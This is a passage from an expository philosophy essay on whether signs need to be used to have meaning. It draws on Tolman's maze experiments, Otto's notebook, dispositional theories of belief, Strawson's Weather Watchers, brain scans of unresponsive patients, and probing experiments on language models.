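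This compromise concedes that content has something to do with use, but still holds that a sign can contain more than its user can get out of it. Its defenders then have to say how much more. Working out the length of the car's route from the card takes only addition, whereas working out the straight-line distance to the finish takes trigonometry. If everything that follows from a sign under the right rule is part of what it means to its user, then a student who has just learned Euclid's axioms already represents every theorem in the book.

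## A rat's knowledge of a maze and Otto's notebook

A student who has just learned Euclid's axioms still has to work out the theorems, while someone who learned a theorem last year and hasn't thought about it since only has to remember it. People and animals store a great deal of knowledge this way, before they have any use for it.

The psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik studied such knowledge in an experiment that they published in 1930. They put hungry rats into a maze of 14 T-shaped units once a day for 17 days. Doors and curtains stopped the rats from seeing past the next junction. One group found food at the end of the maze every day. A second group never found any, and the experimenters simply took these rats out when they reached the end. A third group found nothing for the first ten days, but found food at the end from day 11 onwards. UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life*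 gives approximate averages for the number of wrong turns in a run:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food every day | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| No food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

On day 11 the third group still made as many wrong turns as the rats that never got food, because they found the food only at the end of that run. A day later they did as well as the rats that had always found food, and they went on to do better (Ormrod, 2008). One run with food could hardly have taught them so much, since the rats that had always found food had needed about six runs to get from 16 wrong turns to 5. The third group must have learned a good deal about the maze during the first ten days. Tolman called this *latent learning*, learning that doesn't show in an animal's behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

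### Knowledge without a reason to use it

Suppose that on day 10 a rat had stored the position of a dead end but walked into it anyway. On the present-use view, the stored position meant nothing to the rat, because it wasn't controlling the rat's behaviour. Yet the natural explanation of the rat's success on day 12 is that it already knew where the dead ends were. A defender of present use could reply that the first ten days had only changed the rat's brain physically, and that these changes came to be about the maze once the rat had found food. But the rat learned from finding food only that the end of the maze was worth reaching, not which turns to take, so it is hard to see how finding food could have given the stored changes their content.

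Dispositional use fits the experiment. On day 10 the rats would have taken the right turns if they had expected food at the end. They were hungry all along but had no reason to expect any there. The toy car couldn't use its card's length until it learned to drive slowly when the card was long, whereas the rats needed only a reason to use what they had already learned. The experiment is therefore evidence against present use, but it doesn't show that a sign can have content its user can't use.

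Even without food, the rats went from 30 wrong turns to 16, so some of what they had learned was already guiding them rather than staying latent. Being taken out of the maze may also have been a small reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised the common claim that experiments like this one prove beyond doubt that animals can learn without reward. The case against present use doesn't depend on that claim, because it concerns when the rats used what they had learned, not what made them learn it.

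Psychologists also disagreed about what the rats had stored. According to stimulus-response theories, learning strengthens the connections between what an animal senses and what it does. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that a favourite comparison for this was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Tolman thought instead that rats form a *cognitive map*, an inner record of how the maze is laid out. The difference affects what kind of content the rats' knowledge could have. A tendency to turn left at one door and right at the next has directive content, if any, while a map describes the maze and could guide a rat towards the food box or away from it.

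However, a map alone doesn't make the rat move. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie complained in 1935 that Tolman's theory leaves the rat "buried in thought" at each junction, according to Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning*. Defenders of the use requirement can agree with Guthrie that a theory of inner maps has to explain how the animal uses them.

Latent learning alone doesn't show that the rats had a map, as Jensen points out. In 1946, Tolman, Benjamin Ritchie and Daniel Kalish tried to show that rats do have one. They trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then replaced the path with straight alleys that fanned out. According to Simply Psychology, most of the rats chose the alley that pointed most directly at the food, although they had never walked along it. But Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the results of such experiments and found that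 they replicate poorly and give little evidence that rats take short cuts. Tolman also may not have meant quite what later psychologists thought he did. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading his 1948 paper on these maps as an early case of explaining behaviour by inner representations badly distorts it.

### Place cells and replay

Recordings from rats' brains provide better evidence of a stored map. Place cells, in a part of the brain called the hippocampus, mark the rat's location by firing. Because these cells are connected, activity in one tends to set off the cells for neighbouring places. The cells can therefore fire in order even when the rat isn't moving through those places. While a rat rests or sleeps, they often repeat the order from an earlier run, which neuroscientists call *replay*.

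Similar sequences occur while a rat is travelling. Simply Psychology describes a 2015 experiment in which Andrew Wikenheiser and David Redish recorded rats' place cells as the rats chose between routes to different goals. Brief bursts of firing ran through the cells for places ahead of the rat. These bursts reached further ahead when the rat was making a longer trip, and they predicted which goal it would choose. In another experiment that year, Freyja Ólafsdóttir and colleagues let rats see food in an unexplored part of a maze. Afterwards, the rats' place cells fired in sequences that corresponded to a route through that part.

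Both experiments recorded the cells' activity without altering it, so they don't prove that the sequences cause the rat's choice, but they make it plausible that the rat consults a map before it moves. If internal processing counts as use, the map may be in use while the rat stands still at a junction, and perhaps while it sleeps.

The recordings also suggest a distinction between the map and the rat's use of it. The connections between the cells last, whereas each burst of firing is brief. The cells fire in that order because of their connections, so whatever the brain had stored about the layout was there while the cells were silent. This counts against a defender of present use who says that only the firing has content.

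Shea treats the rat's map as a real example of an animal exploiting a correspondence in structure. On his account, the connections between place cells represent which places are near each other only because the rat's brain uses those connections to find routes. If it never did, each cell could still represent a place, because it fires when the rat is there, but the network would not represent the maze's layout. Shea could still say that a map of a new maze has content before it has led the rat to anything, as he does about a bee's dance at an angle that no bee has danced before, because the rat's brain makes and uses all of its maps in the same general way, which has often been useful.

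### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give an example of a fact stored outside the brain. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, hears about the exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

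They don't claim that people believe everything they could look up. Otto's notebook has four features that make it similar to Inga's memory:

- *A part in guiding action.* When information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- *Reliable access.* He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- *Ready trust.* He automatically accepts what he reads there.
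- *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Otto's notebook differs from an inherited encyclopedia that its owner has never opened. One of the encyclopedia's articles gives the height of a mountain in Peru. She could find the article in a minute when she is at home, and would probably trust it, so the encyclopedia partly meets the conditions of access and trust. But she has never accepted what the article says, because she has never read it, and the encyclopedia doesn't guide what she does. If she needed to know the mountain's height, she might not think of looking there. So she doesn't believe that the mountain has that height.

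Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or because someone had tampered with their memory. But without this condition, it is harder to avoid concluding that someone who consults an online encyclopedia before every decision, and always trusts it, believes the contents of millions of articles they have never seen. Critics call this problem *cognitive bloat*.

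One could also object that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads the entry. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could just as well say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. In both cases, they think, this adds a needless step to the explanation of why the person set off for 53rd Street. But the two addresses combine differently with other information. If Inga and Otto both hear that the police have closed 53rd Street, Inga may realize at once that the museum will be hard to reach, while Otto may not realize it until he next opens his notebook.

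Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa also object that mental states must have underived content, whereas the words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention. Otto's reliance on the entry doesn't make "53rd" the name of a street. This objection may show that the entry isn't part of Otto's mind, but it doesn't show that the entry means nothing to him. Unlike the soldier's family with the grandparent's book, he can read the entry, and he uses it to get to the museum.

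### Two theories of belief

The rats and Otto both have stored information that can go unused. On one theory of belief, believing that the museum is on 53rd Street means having a representation with that content stored in the right way, even if it is never used. Schwitzgebel (2002) says in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that most philosophers of mind think believing something involves having a representation of it in the mind.

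A storage theory has to explain what it means to store a sign "in the right way", because storage alone doesn't separate the statements someone accepts from those they reject, as Sloman's two drawers showed. Otto's notebook might include a page of rumours he doesn't believe. The theory therefore needs something like Clark and Chalmers's condition of ready trust. That condition brings in use because it concerns what a person would do with the stored sign, although they may never use it.

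Schwitzgebel defends a different theory, on which a belief is a cluster of dispositions. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. Some of the relevant dispositions concern behaviour, such as going to the fridge when he wants a beer. Others concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprised if he opens the fridge and finds none. Others concern thought, such as concluding that there is something in the fridge. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Someone with all the dispositions we associate with the belief has it, someone with none of them lacks it, and many people are somewhere in between.

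A disposition can be present without showing. If Joe is stingy, he may not offer a thirsty guest a beer, and he won't offer one if he has blacked out or if speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances *excusing conditions*. When they end, Joe will again behave, think and feel as we would expect of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. Applied to rats, this idea suggests that the lack of food excused the third group's wrong turns. We don't know what a rat feels when it meets an unexpected dead end, but the theory doesn't require any one kind of disposition.

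Schwitzgebel prefers dispositions mainly because representations seem to be either present or absent, whereas people can half believe things, as when they are gradually learning or forgetting a fact. A storage theorist can reply that storage may also be partial. The rats that made 16 wrong turns on day 11 could have stored half the maze well, or the whole maze badly. This reply works less well for self-deception. A man who sincerely says his marriage is happy but dreads going home doesn't seem to have only partly stored the claim that it is happy.

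One can also reject stored representations without accepting that beliefs are dispositions. In *The Nature of Believing*, Hunter holds that to believe something is to be in a position to act, think and feel in the light of a possibility. He thinks believing gives a person new reasons for using the powers they already have, rather than new powers. He also argues that beliefs can't be things inside a person, because if they were, we could count them. It makes sense to ask whether Jones has one lung or two, but little sense to ask whether she has one believing or two that a certain streetcar stops at Garden Avenue.

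Otto's notebook suggests an answer to this argument. If Otto copied the museum's address onto a second page, he would have two entries, but nobody would say he believed twice over that the museum is on 53rd Street. The example supports Hunter's claim that a belief isn't the same as a stored sign. But it leaves open whether Otto could have the belief without any entry, and if he lost the notebook he would no longer know where to go.

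### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Most people have never considered whether the Museum of Modern Art is heavier than a bicycle, but would say at once that it is. Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person has already formed and can retrieve from memory, from dispositions to believe, where the person hasn't formed the belief but would if the question came up. On this distinction, most people have only a disposition to believe that the museum is heavier until someone asks.

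Audi's distinction also applies to the encyclopedia's owner. She is disposed to form a belief about the mountain if she reads the article, but she doesn't have that belief now. The student of geometry may be disposed to believe simple theorems as soon as someone points them out, without already believing them. For theorems with long proofs, the student lacks even this disposition.

The distinction is easy to explain on storage theories, because only someone who has the belief has stored the corresponding representation, but it is harder to draw in terms of dispositions. A person who has never thought about the museum's weight would be astonished to see someone lift the building onto a bicycle rack, and would never plan to do so. They have many of the dispositions that go with believing that the museum is heavier than a bicycle, so on Schwitzgebel's theory it may be quite accurate to say that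 they believe it. If so, a person can have a belief without a stored sign with that content.

For the use requirement, this means that evidence about belief isn't always evidence about signs. Someone's dispositions can show that they believe the museum is heavier than a bicycle without showing whether anything in their brain is about this comparison. The chess program that brought its queen out early raised the same problem.

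### Information cut off from reasoning

Stored information can also control a person's behaviour constantly without being something the person believes. Many linguists think that speakers' brains store rules of grammar that the speakers can't state. These rules help people form sentences and notice when a sentence sounds wrong. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich gives two reasons for denying that such rules are beliefs. People can't become aware of them simply by thinking about them, and the rules are largely cut off from what people believe, so people can't reason from them.

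He illustrates the second reason with an example about the linguist Noam Chomsky. Suppose that your brain uses a certain rule of grammar, and that you come to believe that if this rule is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You won't conclude that he is mistaken just because your brain uses the rule. But if you believed that the rule was correct, perhaps because you had read about it, you probably would. The stored rule can guide your speech but can't serve as a premise in your thinking. Cummins denied for much the same reason that a chess player would believe a rule merely because its program carried it out.

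Use is therefore not enough to make stored information a belief, because the grammar rule is in use whenever the person speaks. Whether the rule means anything to the speaker is a separate question. The rule might mean something to the part of the brain that produces sentences but nothing to the person choosing what to say. If so, whether it has meaning for a system depends on which system one has in mind.

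Otto's entry about the museum is a mixed case by Stich's standards. Until he opens the notebook, the address is as isolated from his other beliefs as the grammar rule. But he can open it whenever he likes and then reason with the address as freely as Inga does, whereas nobody can look up their own grammar rules this way.

### A fact that nothing can bring back

Suppose a woman learned her family's telephone number when she was five. The changes this made in her brain are still there at 60, but no question, photograph or visit to the old house will ever make her remember the number. Does she still believe that it was her family's number?

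If belief requires only storage, the woman has a belief about what the number was. It is idle, and differs from Inga's belief about the museum only in that it will stay idle. This is hard to accept, because the woman would sincerely say that she has no idea what the number was. A storage theorist can avoid this result by also requiring that she be able to access what is stored. The trace isn't a belief by Stich's criteria, since she can neither become aware of it nor reason from it. It doesn't fit Audi's description of a dispositional belief either, because she can't retrieve it. Clark and Chalmers would presumably agree, as they require Otto to have ready access to his notebook. Under that requirement, an entry would stop being one of his beliefs if the notebook were at the bottom of a river.

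If the trace affects nothing, the woman does not have the belief on Schwitzgebel's theory, because someone with none of the relevant dispositions never counts as having it. A blackout excuses Joe because he will act, think and feel as before when he wakes up, but the block on the woman's memory does not excuse her, because her failure to do so covers every situation and never ends. Hunter would also have to deny that she has the belief, because she is in no position to do, think or feel anything in light of the number.

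The case is less clear if the woman can't recall the number but finds it faintly familiar when she sees it in a list with nine others, or if she can relearn it faster than a number she has never known. She has a few of the dispositions that go with the belief, so on Schwitzgebel's theory it isn't quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. If a theory counts the trace as either a belief or not a belief, the answer has to be the same whether or not she finds the number familiar, unless the theory makes access a matter of degree.

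She could also have lost the belief while the trace kept its content. On the dispositional-use view, the trace means nothing to her, because it would not guide her behaviour in any circumstances. On the functional view, it still means that this was the number, because her memory's function was to store such facts for later use. On the usability view, the answer depends on whether access restored by some future treatment would count as an ability she "could acquire". On a no-use theory based on information, the trace has content as long as it carries information about the number, whatever happens to the rest of her brain.

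Suppose a neuroscientist learned to read such traces and told the woman her old number. She would believe it again, but because the neuroscientist told her, as if she had read it in an old telephone directory. The neuroscientist would have learned the number from the trace, much as someone can learn a tree's age by counting the rings in its stump. Defenders of functional use can point out that nothing in the tree has the function of recording its age, whereas the woman's brain stored the number so that she could ring home.

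## Minds that cannot act: the Weather Watchers and unresponsive patients

The woman who had lost her old telephone number could still walk and talk, although one trace in her brain no longer affected anything she did. Philosophers have also imagined minds in which no thought affects behaviour. The best-known example is the Weather Watchers, which Galen Strawson invented in *Mental Reality* (1994). They are intelligent creatures who live scattered over the surface of a planet, "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather" (quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. But their bodies can't produce any behaviour, and they aren't even disposed to behave.

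Suppose one of them believes on a grey morning that the rain will stop by noon, and wants it to. Strawson's argument then runs as follows:

1. We can conceive of the Weather Watchers without contradiction.
2. They have beliefs and desires about the weather.
3. They have no disposition to behave in any way.
4. Therefore neither beliefs nor desires require a disposition to behave.

Beliefs and desires have content, so if the argument is sound and behaviour means bodily movement, present use and dispositional use are both wrong as accounts of meaning. Functional use also fails, because natural selection favours inner states through what they lead an animal to do, and the Watchers' states lead them to do nothing. If their ancestors could move, their beliefs may once have had functions, but these would have lapsed, as the function of an emu's wings has.

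### Pain that nobody shows

In an older thought experiment, from *Brains and Behaviour*, Putnam (1968) argues against *logical behaviourism*, the view that all talk about mental events can be translated into talk about actual or possible behaviour. He imagines "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but mention it only in pleasant, even voices.

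A behaviourist might answer that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking, knowing their multiplication tables and sharing the adults' code. Nobody in the community then cries out, even as a baby. If one adult gave up the code and began to groan, while saying that his pains were no worse than before, the behaviourist would have to accept that the whole species could feel pain. Putnam thinks it absurd that we could properly say this only if that one man had lived.

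Putnam's "super-super-spartans" have stopped even talking about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute and disgrace his family, but he says nothing. Putnam concludes that no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain, not even one about how they would normally behave. He compares pain and groaning to polio and its symptoms. The disease causes the symptoms but isn't identical with them. After the polio virus was discovered, doctors decided that some people with all the symptoms had never had polio, because they didn't have the virus.

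Schwitzgebel thinks Putnam's case of the super-super-spartans is weak because they could scream but stop themselves. Pain may still dispose a super-super-spartan to scream even though his fear of disgrace always prevents it, just as sugar would still be soluble on a planet whose inhabitants kept their only pool of water pure by stopping anything from dissolving in it. This reply doesn't work for the Weather Watchers, because they have no disposition to behave that something could be blocking. The Watchers are also a better case for studying meaning, since a belief about rain is clearly about something, whereas it is doubtful that a pain is.

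### Does the story assume its conclusion?

Someone who thinks that believing involves being disposed to behave will find the description of the Watchers contradictory, like "married bachelor". On this view, Strawson has simply said that his creatures have beliefs, without showing that creatures without behaviour could have them. The Royal Institute of Philosophy explains a similar complaint about zombies, imaginary beings that are disposed to behave exactly as conscious people do but aren't conscious. The complaint is that an argument from the possibility of zombies already assumes that behaviourism is false. Opponents of behaviourism can reply that they can tell such stories in any amount of detail without contradiction.

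Putnam considers whether a story that seems coherent may hide an absurdity. The standard example was that all distances doubled at midnight. If length is only a relation to a standard, such as a measuring rod, nothing would have changed. Putnam replies that even this example fails, because if the speed of light stayed the same, light would seem to travel half as fast the next morning. He adds that behaviourists' only way to detect hidden absurdities is to dismiss whatever can't be tested.

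Putnam also argues that his story about the super-super-spartans can be tested. Suppose scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains and learn to decode them into sentences that match people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent English about unbearable pain, the best explanation would be that they were in pain. Astronomers reason similarly when they identify cadmium in the sun from its light alone. Further evidence could overturn the conclusion, such as a second kind of wave that decoded into boasts about fooling the people of Earth.

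Testing whether the Watchers have thoughts would be harder. Strawson assumes that anything with a mind is physical, so scientists could examine a Watcher's brain. But Putnam's scientists can check their code against what ordinary people say they are thinking, and no Watcher has ever said anything. This silence makes it difficult to know what the Watchers think, but it doesn't show that they have no thoughts.

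### Wanting what one can't bring about

The philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, whose 2017 chapter the blog post discusses, hold that a desire is a disposition to act, so they deny that the Watchers have desires. They say someone can want something only if there is at least one kind of act that she doesn't consider useless for bringing it about. They add that nobody can want what she thinks is already the case. The post objects that desires would then vanish and reappear too easily. Suppose a woman wants God to exist, comes to believe that he does, and later loses her faith. It is more natural to say that she wanted the same thing throughout than that her desire disappeared while she believed.

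People also seem to want many things that they can't or shouldn't bring about themselves. Roughley's *Wanting and Affect* mentions a mother who wants her child to apologise without being told to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers who connect desire with action may say that such attitudes are only wishes. Wall's *Are there passive desires?* (2009) argues instead that they are real desires and involve a disposition to act, even when acting would prevent the person from getting what she wants.

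Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, agrees with Strawson that desires can exist without dispositions to act. He considers "whimsical" desires, such as wanting the sun to shine on some day in the far future. Milligan argues that concern for another person can make such desires serious, though they may look like idle speculation. Suppose a man's best friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. If the man understands the paper and wants his friend to be right, he also wants the substance to be water. Yet he can do nothing to make it water, and the planet itself doesn't interest him.

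One could object that the man would act if he thought he could make a difference. Milligan replies that this reasoning attributes too many dispositions. It would imply that Gandhi was disposed to commit murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to think murder desirable. Milligan therefore says that a disposition's trigger can't include a change in what someone thinks desirable, or in which acts they think would bring it about. He also accepts Strawson's rule that a trigger can't turn something into an agent. Otherwise a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone made it into a suitable person. This rule seems to stop a defender of dispositional use from saying that the Watchers would act if they had working bodies.

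Milligan's restriction is too strict for a theory of meaning. Tolman's rats would have avoided the dead ends on day 10 if they had believed that reaching the end of the maze would get them food. But gaining that belief would have changed their beliefs about which acts bring about a desired outcome, so Milligan would have to say that the rats were only disposed to *become* disposed to avoid the dead ends. With his restriction, dispositional use would imply that what the rats had stored had no content on day 10.

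Even if all these attitudes are only wishes, the Watchers remain a problem for the use requirement, because a wish that the rain would stop is as much about the rain as a desire is. Döring and Eker's reply also does not apply to the Watchers' beliefs.

### Does thinking count as behaviour?

Milligan notes that the behaviour Strawson has in mind is overt and public, unlike mental arithmetic. The Watchers can't move, but one of them can see dark clouds, expect rain, infer that the ground will soon be wet and feel disappointed. Its expectation guides what it thinks and feels next. If internal processing counts as behaviour, the Watchers meet the use requirement and are not a counterexample to it.

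Schwitzgebel can reach a similar result without counting thought as behaviour, because his theory of belief includes dispositions to think and feel. A Watcher that expects rain has none of the usual bodily dispositions, but it is disposed to feel surprised if the afternoon stays dry.

Some defenders of the use requirement can't give this reply. Rosenberg and Anderson count a mental process as an action only if its results help to direct movements. The Watchers' thoughts never do this, so the guidance theory implies that the Watchers represent nothing. A logical behaviourist would also object to calling thought behaviour, since behaviour was appealing partly because other people can observe it.

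However, not every internal effect of a thought can count as a use of it. A thought about rain may slightly warm a Watcher's brain, but that is not a use. Concluding that the ground will be wet is a better candidate. But calling that step an inference assumes that the states involved already have content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Sloman's idea of checking may help here. A Watcher could compare its expectation of rain with what it later sees, and rely less on dark clouds as a sign of rain if the afternoon stays dry. We can describe this correction as a change in how some inner states respond to others, without first saying what those states mean. Sloman's program without a camera or arm could at least send messages, but a Watcher could check its expectations without sending any. However, the Watchers can't plan and carry out actions, which Sloman considers the deepest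 link between truth and the satisfaction of desires.

Strawson relies on experience instead of use. He defines a *mental being* as one that has experiences or is currently able to have them, and holds that only mental beings can have mental properties. A machine can sort squares and circles by dropping them through holes of different shapes, but this ability is not mental. Strawson says this is an intuition, not an argument. He also explores, without insisting on it, the view that only experiences really have content. On that view, a man in dreamless sleep has no states with content, even if he believes that water is wet. The view therefore has the same difficulty with stored beliefs as an account based on present use.

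Strawson's account of desire emphasises pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that creatures unable to act would still seem to want whatever would please them. Roughley agrees that the Watchers show that wanting isn't a disposition to act, but he thinks the same kind of thought experiment shows that it doesn't require pleasure either. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who feel neither pleasure nor displeasure but still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. For Roughley, wanting something is having an attitude that one could express by saying "Let it be the case". He thinks wanting does require the ability to believe, because a creature can't set standards for how things should be without some conception of how things are.

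Even the Weather Watchers use their thoughts, since they compare what they believe about the weather with the standards they have set. To remove use altogether, we must imagine a Watcher that thinks of rain once, without this leading to any comparison, memory, feeling or further thought. Strawson could say that the thought is about rain because of what it is like to have it. But it is hard to see what would make it a thought about rain rather than a waterfall, or more than an experience of something grey and shimmering. The original Watchers are easier to imagine partly because their thoughts are connected with one another, as ours are.

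### Commands followed only in the brain

Strawson's argument may also apply to real people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people whose brain injuries have removed their dispositions to act. Paralysis alone needn't remove them. Milligan points out that it is frustrating partly because a paralysed person still has dispositions that don't lead to actions.

Putnam presented his paper about V-waves in 1961. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a study in *Science* that used a much cruder way of detecting unspoken thoughts. Their patient was a 23-year-old woman who had suffered a severe brain injury in a road accident. Five months later she was awake at times but didn't respond to anything people said, and she met the criteria for a vegetative state, in which patients show no sign of awareness. The researchers asked her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through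 the rooms of her house, for 30 seconds at a time with rests in between, while a scanner measured changes in blood flow and oxygen in her brain.

When they asked her to imagine tennis, activity increased in an area involved in planning movements. When they asked her to imagine her house, it increased in areas involved in finding one's way. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically, without any decision by the patient. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity continued for the full 30 seconds, until they told her to rest, which would be surprising for an automatic response to a single word.

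In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues used the same two tasks to ask a patient questions. He imagined tennis for one answer and his house for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of six questions about his life, such as his father's name. For the sixth, the relevant areas showed almost no activity. He was apparently using stored beliefs as well as understanding commands, although the researchers couldn't communicate with him at his bedside.

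In a 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Yelena Bodien and colleagues looked for such responses in a much larger group of 353 adults with disorders of consciousness, at six centres in several countries. Staff first tested at the bedside whether each patient visibly followed spoken commands. The researchers then looked for brain responses to commands using the same kind of scanner, electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity, or both. They might tell a patient to imagine opening and closing a hand, then to stop, repeating these instructions over several minutes.

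| Behaviour at the bedside | Patients | Response to commands in brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The second row shows that the tests found no response in 69 of the 112 patients (62%) who visibly followed commands. Some of these patients may have been drowsy, or unable to keep imagining something for long enough. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the words meant nothing to a patient. She might also have understood the command and chosen to ignore it, like a super-super-spartan who suppresses even the activity that would give him away.

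The tests' false positive rate is harder to estimate, because nobody had an independent way of knowing which of the 241 silent patients understood. If each method gave a false positive in 5% of patients, we would expect fewer than 25 false positives among the 241, even if every patient had taken both tests. There were 60 positive results. The patients were also not a random sample, so the figure of 25% may not hold for all patients like them.

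If a sign had meaning for someone only when it affected their outward behaviour, the word "tennis" would have meant nothing to the woman in the scanner. This is hard to believe, because the two commands led to different activity in her brain, which lasted until she heard the instruction to stop. But she isn't a counterexample to the use requirement in general, because the commands guided what her brain did. The researchers concluded from these effects that she understood the commands, so their method can't identify a patient to whom words mean something without affecting her brain.

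Someone who thinks meaning requires outward behaviour could still appeal to dispositions. Perhaps the woman would have raised her hand on request if the connections between her brain and her muscles had been working. Milligan's restrictions seem to allow this, since repairing the connections wouldn't change her beliefs or turn her into an agent for the first time. The patients are therefore better evidence against requiring actual movement than against requiring a disposition to move. To refute the second requirement, we would need a patient who understood commands but whose injury had removed the disposition. A scan of someone imagining tennis doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show whether she also tries to move and fails.

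## Information that can be read from a language model

Researchers can find a pattern inside a language model and then change it to see what happens, which they usually can't do with a pattern in a patient's brain scan. When the model receives a text, it converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and recalculates them in a series of steps called *layers*. It uses the last list to calculate how likely each possible next word is. Researchers can record all the activations, overwrite any of them and run the same text again, so they can test whether the model uses a piece of information or merely contains it.

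### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the model's activations alone. For example, an invented network might read a phrase such as "The teachers near the gate" or "The key on the table" and continue it with "is" or "are". Halfway through its computation, its activations are just two numbers, *a* and *b*. Researchers want to know if these numbers carry information about whether the subject is a person.

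They collect 1,000 phrases, half about people and half about things, and label each one. Singular and plural subjects are equally common in both halves. They run every phrase through the network and record *a* and *b*. The probe calculates a score, *ua* + *vb* + *w*, and converts it into a probability:

P(person) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The numbers *u*, *v* and *w* start at random values. After each guess, the training procedure compares the guess with the label and adjusts the three numbers slightly to reduce the error. The network doesn't change. Suppose training ends with *u* = 0, *v* = 4 and *w* = 0. For "The teachers near the gate", *a* is 1.1 and *b* is 0.9, so the score is 3.6 and the probe gives a probability of 97% that the subject is a person. For "The key on the table", *a* is −1.1 and *b* is −0.9, so the score is −3.6 and the probability is 3%.

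The researchers train the probe on 800 phrases and test it on the other 200, so that it can't succeed just by memorising labels. This division is part of the standard set-up, which *Conditional probing* (2021) describes formally. The probe gets 190 of the 200 test phrases right, or 95%, whereas guessing would give about 50%.

*Mutual information* expresses this result in bits. *Representation in large language models* defines it as

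I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Before anyone consults the probe, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the subject is a person. If the probe makes mistakes equally often about people and things, about 0.29 bits remain afterwards. The probe's answer therefore carries about 0.71 bits of information. The activations must carry at least as much, because the probe has no other source.

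If a state represents whatever it carries information about, the researchers need no further experiment. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that theories of this kind explain why probes matter to the question of representation and pose no special obstacle to language models representing the world. The researchers do need a second experiment if a state must also be used by the system to count as a representation.

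### Deleting what the probe reads

The rest of the invented network chooses the verb. It calculates the score 2*a* + 0*b* and converts it into the probability of "are" with the same formula. For "The teachers near the gate" the score is 2.2, so the probability of "are" is 90%.

The researchers now set *b* to zero for every phrase. A new probe trained on the altered states does no better than guessing, so the information about people is gone. But the network still gives "are" a probability of 90% after "The teachers near the gate", and its output is unchanged for all 1,000 phrases. If the researchers instead change *a* from 1.1 to −1.1, the probability of "are" falls to 10% and the network continues the phrase with "is".

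Changes like these are *interventions*. They show that the network chooses its verb by using *a*, which tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. They also show that it doesn't use the information in *b*, which, like the length of the toy car's card, is useful only to an observer. *Mallory*, a Brains Blog discussion of representation in language models, makes the general point that one can add ways for a medium to vary without adding operations that use the new variation.

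*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates two claims: that a property can be read from a network's state, and that later computation uses this state to produce the output. The hypothesis is that networks encode properties as directions in the space of their activations, so that a simple weighted sum, like the one a probe computes, can read them. Even if this is true of some property, the network may not use that property.

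### The early experiments

Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that networks can encode properties of language that they don't need for the task they learned. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from networks' activations, compared the effects on the output, and found that a probe's accuracy at reading a property doesn't necessarily track how important the property is to what the network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as evidence that reading a property from a network doesn't show whether or where the network uses it.

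In the best-known early experiment to show a network using information that a probe had found in it, the network was trained on the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network on millions of games, each written only as a list of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. The network still learned to continue a game with a legal move up to 99.99% of the time.

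The model might have done this by memorising games. To check, the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible lines of play, then tested it on games that included them. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. Probes could also read the state of each square from the model's activations. At first only complex probes succeeded, because the researchers had asked whether a square held a black disc, a white disc or none. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple linear probe was enough if they asked whether the disc was "mine" or "yours".

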